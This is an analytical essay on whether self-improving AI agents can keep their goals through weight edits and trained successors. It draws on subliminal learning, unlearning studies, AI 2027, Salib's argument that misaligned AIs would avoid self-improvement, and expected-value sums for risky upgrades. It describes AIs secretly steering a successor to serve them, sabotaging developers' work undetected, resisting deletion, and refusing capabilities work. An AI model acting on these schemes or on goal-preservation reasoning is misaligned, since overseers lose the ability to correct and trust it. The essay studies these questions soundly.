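In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal in one word, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no comparable change.

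Teachers passed on worse dispositions in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code, its students gave harmful answers to open questions up to about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

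The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues say share the same initial weights. If the numbers contained a hidden code that any model could pick up, the effect would have appeared across other models too, so it seems to depend on the two models starting from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and some training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that records how each output changes with each weight, for whatever inputs the student will see. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

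αJᵀJΔ

where α depends on the step size. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

Δᵀ(αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves at least partly in the same direction unless the change doesn't affect the copied outputs. This is true whether the inputs are sums, poems or random numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its table of slopes is different, so the two J's no longer form a square and the result could have either sign.

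Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version and illustrate it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three meaningless outputs in addition to its ten outputs for the digits. A student network learned to match only those three, and only on images of random noise, but could then identify more than half of the real digits, compared with 10 percent by guessing. A student with different initial weights learned nothing useful about digits.

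*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares changing a trained network with training a fresh one. Unlearning means making a trained model lose an ability, usually by training its existing weights further. The ability often returns after a little retraining, which suggests that it was still in the weights. To test this, the researchers trained one small network on everything and another on everything except one skill. They then trained the first to imitate the second until the two behaved almost identically. The first network still relearned the skill much faster than the second. A third network, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the second, relearned the skill about as slowly as the second did.

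Their practical method needs no network that never had the skill. It suppresses the skill by ordinary unlearning, then blends the suppressed weights θ with random ones N:

θ′ = (1 − a)θ + abN

The setting a controls how much of the old network the noise replaces, and b controls the size of the noise. Distillation from the suppressed model then restores the network's other abilities. More noise makes the removal more durable, but the damage takes more distillation to repair. In one test, networks had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. On this test and one that removed Korean from a bilingual model, the removal was about as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

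A self-modifying agent that wants to get rid of a flaw should start its successor from random weights, because an ability or habit that no longer shows in the agent's outputs mostly won't carry over. But a random start can also lose traits the agent wants to keep. If a scruple affects the agent's choices in one situation in a million, and the training examples include none of those situations, nothing in the examples would teach the scruple to a successor with a random start. A shared start might carry it over, along with flaws that the agent doesn't know it has.

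The agent can't always give its successor the same initial weights it had, because a network with a new architecture has different weights. The improvements that make a successor most worth building therefore tend to stop traits from passing through this hidden channel. Both sets of experiments also used simple traits and fairly small models, and nobody has shown that a complicated set of goals would pass from teacher to student by either route, let alone unchanged.

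### The first update to a new network

A newly trained network starts going out of date immediately. If it learned its facts in June and the president changes in January, it needs a correction. Developers are also interested in more than correcting facts. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Demis Hassabis said in January that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning in use after training ends.

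Training a fresh successor removes the damage that earlier edits caused. But if the successor is an ordinary learned network, it stores overlapping features as its predecessor did, so editing its weights disturbs other functions in much the same way. Springer and colleagues found that models trained for longer were easier to damage, so a successor trained on more text may be even more fragile than its predecessor.

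The agent can avoid most edits by keeping new facts in notes until it trains its next successor, which learns them from its training data. It could also limit its edits and start again from a clean network well before reaching the number at which a method like MEMIT is known to fail. This works for corrections that can wait or that fit in a note. A skill the agent learns mid-job, such as a feel for how a particular chemical plant behaves, is harder to write down, and the agent would have to choose between changing its weights and doing without the skill until the next training run.

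### A chain of successors

An agent that wanted to become much more capable would probably build a chain of successors, each building the next. This could make it easier to pass on goals. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each system in such a chain has to align only a slightly more capable successor, rather than a mind vastly smarter than itself. The work that goes into supervision also grows along the chain, because each generation is a better supervisor than the last.

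The essay is about AIs that serve human developers, and it gives two ways for a weaker system to train a stronger one. Many agents that can each handle a year-long research project could together grade a single agent on a two-year project. Or the trainer could use questions whose answers it already knows, such as forecasts of events that have since happened, to score a student that forecasts better than it does.

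One commenter objects that both methods still need a reliable way to judge whether a change has made the successor more trustworthy. A trainer can check a forecast against what happened, but no record shows what a successor will do once nobody can stop it. Ability is much easier to confirm. For example, an agent could ask its successor to earn a trillion dollars, which would be hard to fake without being very capable. At some point in the chain, an agent may therefore be able to build a stronger successor but unable to tell whether that successor shares its goals.

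A self-modifier that can't easily check whether a successor shares its goals might instead set a stricter requirement that is easier to check. For example, it could accept only successors whose reasoning it can read in full, even if that rules out most successors that do share its goals. Nobody has yet found such a requirement that is both easy to check and strict enough to guarantee shared goals.

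Small errors can add up to a dangerous change over many generations, even if each step looks safe. If each successor keeps 99 percent of what its builder valued, and the losses are independent, about 90 percent of the original values remain after ten generations and about 37 percent after a hundred. This only illustrates the problem, since real goals don't come in percentages and losing one value could be worse than losing many others.

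Errors don't have to accumulate like this if something pulls each generation back towards the original. Let d be the distance between the current goals and the first agent's, let e be the new error at each step, and let c be the share of the existing distance that each generation corrects:

d_new = (1 − c)d + e

With no correction, d grows to 100e after a hundred generations. If c is 0.1, d never exceeds 10e, however long the chain becomes.

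The essay predicts some correction. It describes a "basin of instruction following", in which a system that follows instructions fairly well is told to build one that follows them better, and does so. That could happen if the system cares about what the developers want and knows that it understands this imperfectly. The successor of a superintelligence that cares only about its own goals has no such reason to correct errors. If its goals have drifted, it will try to pass on the drifted goals, because they are now its own. For c to be above zero, each generation would have to want what the first agent wanted, and the first agent, or a faithful record of its judgements, would have to remain available for comparison.

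The essay also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about where the chain can begin. Their book argues that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, and would therefore be too dangerous to trust until the problem was solved. The essay replies that agents that can be trusted with year-long research tasks would be enough. This disagreement matters a great deal for human safety but less for a superintelligence deciding how to improve itself, because the superintelligence already trusts the first member of the chain.

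### The successor in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes this handover month by month at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems double the pace of its algorithmic progress, then triple it in January 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the company relies on it to design the next model.

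The forecast's dates have since moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. After METR's findings at Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the current pace is several months ahead of the original scenario. The comparison is loose, since METR measured benchmark scores and the scenario counted only algorithmic progress.

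OpenBrain wants the successor, Agent-5, to obey the company's written specification. Agent-4 has other goals and secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve it instead. In the ending where the company keeps using Agent-4, it works out much of what its own network does and turns the network into something between weights and ordinary code, with important concepts, including values, written in explicitly. Agent-4 needs this understanding to build a successor it can trust, so the scenario doesn't treat understanding and succession as alternatives.

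Agent-4's values are a jumble of competing drives, and it doesn't try to copy them. It gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can gain resources and work out later what it wants. This is a clever way to avoid having to state one's goals, and a real agent might try it. Agent-5 needs only to identify Agent-4 and protect it, which is much simpler than sharing all of its values. But Agent-5 still has to learn that goal through a process that could go slightly wrong, and it could interpret "safe" in ways Agent-4 didn't intend, such as keeping Agent-4 intact on a disk and never running it again.

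## Whether the risk would make a capable agent hold back

An agent could change its goals without noticing when it edits its own weights, or fail to pass them on when it trains a successor. If it can't rule out these errors, it might decide to stay as it is. Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to improve themselves because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But greater ability would also help an agent pursue the wrong goals, so creating such an agent would be a serious mistake.

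In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. Salib writes of what AIs "fear", but the argument requires only that they plan well enough to act as if they feared something.

### An AI's reasons to fear a better one

Salib takes three premises from the usual argument that advanced AI endangers people:

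1. Almost any goal can go with any level of ability, so a more capable system won't automatically share its maker's goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, which can bring it into conflict with its maker.
3. Alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard.

All three apply whether the maker is a person or an AI. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. When the maker tries to intervene, the new system destroys it.

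The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because an AI seems to have an advantage over people, who can't write down everything they value. It could copy the formula that scored its own training. Salib replies that copying the formula may only create a competitor. If the formula rewards each system for the paperclips it makes itself, the stronger system gains by taking the weaker one's metal.

Scoring both systems on one shared total would avoid that conflict, but the AI may not have learned to value what the formula rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which other researchers trained an AI to open chests with single-use keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

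An AI trained to make paper clips might similarly come to value bending metal into clips. If it trained a successor with the same scoring formula, the successor might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would score better, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goal among its weights and transfer it to the successor.

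Salib concludes that aligning a better AI is about as hard for an AI as for a person. That may be too pessimistic, since an AI has a working example of its own goals to study and copy. The conclusion also depends on alignment being hard for people. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short forum post, makes this condition explicit, arguing that an AI with goals nobody intended won't improve itself quickly unless it can solve the alignment problem.

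### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk of doing so, and aligning the result with its current goals. The table shows Salib's initial ratings of the danger to people, assuming the AI's goals conflict with theirs.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
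|---|---|---|
| Improving, grasping, aligning | Improves until it grasps the risk, then waits until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, grasping | Improves without a pause | High |
| Grasping, improving, aligning | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| Grasping, aligning, improving | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Aligning, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

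Salib expects easier abilities to arrive first, and ranks grasping the risk as the easiest. To grasp it, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it has to know this and be good at AI research. Aligning the result is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system don't produce an aligned one. Likewise, most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

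If this ranking is right, the order is grasping, improving, aligning, and an AI of roughly human ability would stop and work on alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at about that level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first. The orders in which aligning comes first worry Salib less than the table suggests, because they are likely only if aligning is easy, in which case people would probably manage it too.

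AI systems have taken on more of the work of building their successors, and progress has not slowed. That is weak evidence about whether the systems would choose to hold back, because people still decide whether the work goes ahead.

A more serious weakness of the ranking is that a system can improve itself by trial and error without considering its goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code this way, and its procedure doesn't check whether a new version has the same goals as the old one. Salib considers systems with no awareness of their goals a serious danger, but regards them as tools that people use to improve AI and leaves them out of the argument. That is reasonable for an argument about what AIs would want, but rapid improvement could still begin before any AI capable of objecting exists.

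### An altered agent would not want to change back

One reply to Salib is that an AI doesn't need to build a separate system. It could change itself a little at a time, check the results and restore a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib answers that if the improved system, AI2, would not share an agent's goals, the agent should "neither create AI2 nor become AI2".

The backup may not help, because the altered agent decides whether to use it. Suppose an agent that wants to cure diseases edits itself and comes to care only about collecting medical data. If it considers restoring its old weights, it will keep whichever version would collect more data, which is the new one. Salib wrote in a reply to a commenter that such an agent would not want to revert. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare some self-modifications to drug addiction,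 where a person can take a step by mistake and then never be willing to reverse it.

*Embedded Agency* likewise finds "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping those goals the same over time. But the forum user truepath suspects, in *truepath's shortform*, that alignment is much easier for an agent expanding its own abilities than for one creating a new kind of intelligence from scratch. Small edits do have that advantage, because they start from a network that already has the goals. Testing edits on a copy also avoids the problem of reverting them, but only until the original hands control to the copy.

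Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option to self-modify is harmless to an ideal agent only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would have by then might give itself a goal that was trivial to satisfy.

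### When a risky improvement is worth it

Salib's argument gives an agent a reason for caution, but a risk can be worth taking. Suppose an improvement would multiply how much of its goal an agent achieves by 1 + g, but has a probability p of destroying the goal, after which the agent achieves none of it. Set what it would achieve unchanged at 1. On average, the improvement is worth making if

(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, or p < g/(1 + g)

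For an improvement that doubles achievement, g is 1 and the agent should accept any risk below 50 percent. For a gain of 5 percent, the limit is just under 4.8 percent. So an agent might reasonably refuse a small upgrade and accept a large one that is much more dangerous.

The limit changes if failure is better or worse than achieving nothing. If the damage would only halve what the agent achieves, a 5 percent gain justifies a risk of up to about 9 percent. If the altered agent would undo as much as the original would have achieved, even a chance to double that achievement justifies a risk of no more than a third.

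The risk accumulates over repeated improvements. With a 1 percent risk at each step, the chance that the agent's goals are intact after fifty steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. If each step also increases what the agent achieves by 5 percent, an agent whose goals survive achieves about 11.5 times as much as before. The average over all outcomes, counting lost goals as zero, is about 6.9 times. An agent that cares only about the average would carry on, despite an about 40 percent chance of losing everything.

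Most goals can only be achieved up to a limit, though. If an agent already expects to achieve 99 percent of what is possible, no improvement can add more than the last 1 percent, so it should refuse any risk above 1 percent. A superintelligence with a modest goal might therefore stop improving early, while one that wanted as many paper clips as possible would keep finding improvements worth the risk.

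Waiting may also be better than either accepting or refusing. Suppose an edit would double what the agent can achieve but now carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and a year of research would reduce that risk to 1 percent. On average, the agent would achieve 1.8 times as much by acting now and 1.98 times as much by acting next year, before counting any loss from the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than about 9 percent of everything the agent could achieve. An agent with plans for the next thousand years and no competitors would lose very little by waiting.

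These sums assume that the agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine agents whose choices can each fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They show that self-modification can then cause a loss that grows exponentially. In the worst case, the loss after t steps reaches

ε / γᵗ⁻¹

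until nothing is left to lose. Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward compared with this one's.

If γ is 0.9, a loss of one unit fifty steps from now counts as only about 0.005 units today. An agent with an ε of 0.01 may therefore accept a modification that causes that loss. With these values, the worst-case loss grows from 0.01 units to the maximum of 10 in about 67 steps.

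Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals fare much better, because their losses don't grow over time. They never make a change that looks bad to them, and their view of what is bad is nearly right. But Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent can carry out any modification it chooses, so their result about choosing badly doesn't cover a well-chosen weight edit with unforeseen side effects.

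### Rivals and the threat of shutdown

The calculation so far assumes that an agent can safely stay as it is. But a rival might overtake it, or its developers might replace it. Let s be the probability that it survives with its goals intact if it holds back, and suppose the improvement would remove the threat completely. The improvement is then worth making if

p < 1 − s/(1 + g)

| Gain from the improvement | Chance of surviving unchanged | Highest risk worth taking |
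|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

A threat most affects an agent's decisions about small improvements, which it would otherwise refuse. But the threat matters only if the improvement would help the agent avoid it. If a slightly better planner is just as likely to be shut down, s applies to both choices and the original limit applies again.

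Early misaligned AIs could face a large threat and have little ability to improve themselves safely. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that such an AI should expect more capable successors to replace it. The AI might want to influence how its developers train the next model. But the developers failed to align the AI with their goals, and it is unclear why the AI would do better at aligning a successor with its own, especially in secret and with less feedback. It might still try, because if it has a 2 percent chance of getting its way by doing nothing, a plan with a 10 percent chance of success is an improvement.

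Competition could also push AIs into improvements that none of them wants. Salib thinks they might avoid this more easily than people do. They could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves at first. But showing code would prove little if their plans were in their weights and no AI could read them.

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges future AIs to refuse such work and argues that most of them have little to gain from it. A model that helps build the next one is creating its replacement, and the company may stop running it as soon as the replacement is ready. One commenter replies that an AI could reason, as companies do now, that another company's AI will do the work if it refuses.

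Another commenter thinks careful agents could still win. They would improve more slowly than careless ones, but a lead of a few months might keep a careful agent ahead until it could stop the others. This is a guess, and it depends on the careful agent starting first.

### Improvements that hardly touch goals

An agent could avoid the risk of changing its weights and still improve itself by running on faster chips or making more copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but notes that the agent might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice. A large change in speed alone could also affect what an agent does. A human mind running a thousand times faster would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow, and might come to want different things.

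Every copy would also be a competitor to an agent that wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions. Critics suggest that an agent could delete each copy once its task is finished and forbid copies from copying themselves. This would limit how far they could drift, though a copy with self-centred goals might object to being deleted.

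Salib also replies that the safer improvements are less likely to transform an agent's abilities, but this seems doubtful for copying. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 emulations of excellent researchers run at ten times normal speed, and estimates that within months they would do far more alignment research than the whole field has so far. An agent could use copies of itself in the same way to reduce the risk of its next major change.

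A capable agent could also build specialists too limited to become rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a fictional AI called Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with a video version, Sable makes versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field, such as biomedicine, but damaged so that they follow orders. The loss of other abilities is deliberate here and makes the new system safer for its maker.

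Some critics expect an agent to begin with safe changes to itself and move on to riskier ones. It might first connect itself to a calculator or a search engine, learn from the experience, and use its new abilities to check a deeper change. This seems the most likely way for a cautious agent to proceed. The approach would work less well if connecting to a calculator taught the agent little about editing its own judgement.

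Critics also argue that simple goals are easier to preserve, so a paper-clip maximizer would improve itself while an agent with humane values held back. That would be bad for people, because caution would restrain only the agents they had least reason to fear. But a goal that is simple to state may be stored in a complicated way. The AI that learned to value bending metal was trained with a simple formula, but it would still have to find what it had learned among billions of weights. The objection is stronger for an agent whose goal is written in code.

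### Careless agents and human developers

Even if most agents would hold back, the few that don't could determine what happens. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99 percent chance of refusing a dangerous improvement, the chance that all of them refuse is about 37 percent. The agent that goes ahead may care little about keeping its goals, or it may have underestimated the risk. If all 100 estimate the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to act first, and its estimate is probably too low.

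One answer is that agents indifferent to their own goals should be rare, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. This argument is more convincing for agents with stable, long-range goals than for today's AI agents, which are language models running in a loop until they finish a task. If someone asks one of today's agents to speed up some code, it will normally do so without considering whether the code will help train a competitor.

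Human developers could also make the change themselves. Manheim concedes that a company can retrain a model that refuses, or punish refusals, until it gets one that cooperates. A commenter adds that companies could use monitoring to stop an AI from secretly doing poor work. Salib suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results, but they would have to avoid detection for a long time.

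Another commenter describes a role-playing exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned and refused to improve themselves rapidly, because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. People normally play the AIs in such exercises, so the refusal shows that people find Salib's reasoning natural, but it is weak evidence of how AIs would behave.

### Risk to the agent and risk to people

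An outcome that is bad for the agent isn't necessarily bad for people. An AI planning to build a biological weapon becomes less dangerous if it damages its knowledge of chemistry, but more dangerous if it damages its caution and keeps its other abilities. The models that turned hostile after training on insecure code were still coherent, so a network can lose good behaviour without becoming incapable.

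Goal drift is also unlikely to help people by luck. Most possible goals give no weight to human welfare, so an agent that drifts away from one harmful goal will probably arrive at another. An agent that began with good goals has much more to lose. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* warns that if an AI decided on reflection that it would rather have other goals, it could in an afternoon undo whatever humane ones its developers had given it. Fear of side effects wouldn't prevent such a deliberate change.

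An agent that can preserve its goals perfectly has removed the risk to itself, but if its goals conflict with people's, it is more dangerous than an agent that has to hold back. Even a well-meaning agent could take risks that people would reject. By the simple calculation, a doubling is worth a 40 percent chance of disaster, but few people would bet their society's future on those terms. An agent that served them faithfully would have to give more weight to the possible loss.

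An agent that holds back from improving itself would give people more time to solve alignment, but it could still cause serious harm. Salib points out that AIs could hack computer systems, deceive people or control weapons without improving themselves. And if an agent wanted to be sure nobody ever built a more capable rival, it would have to control AI research everywhere, which would require nearly as much power as taking over the world.
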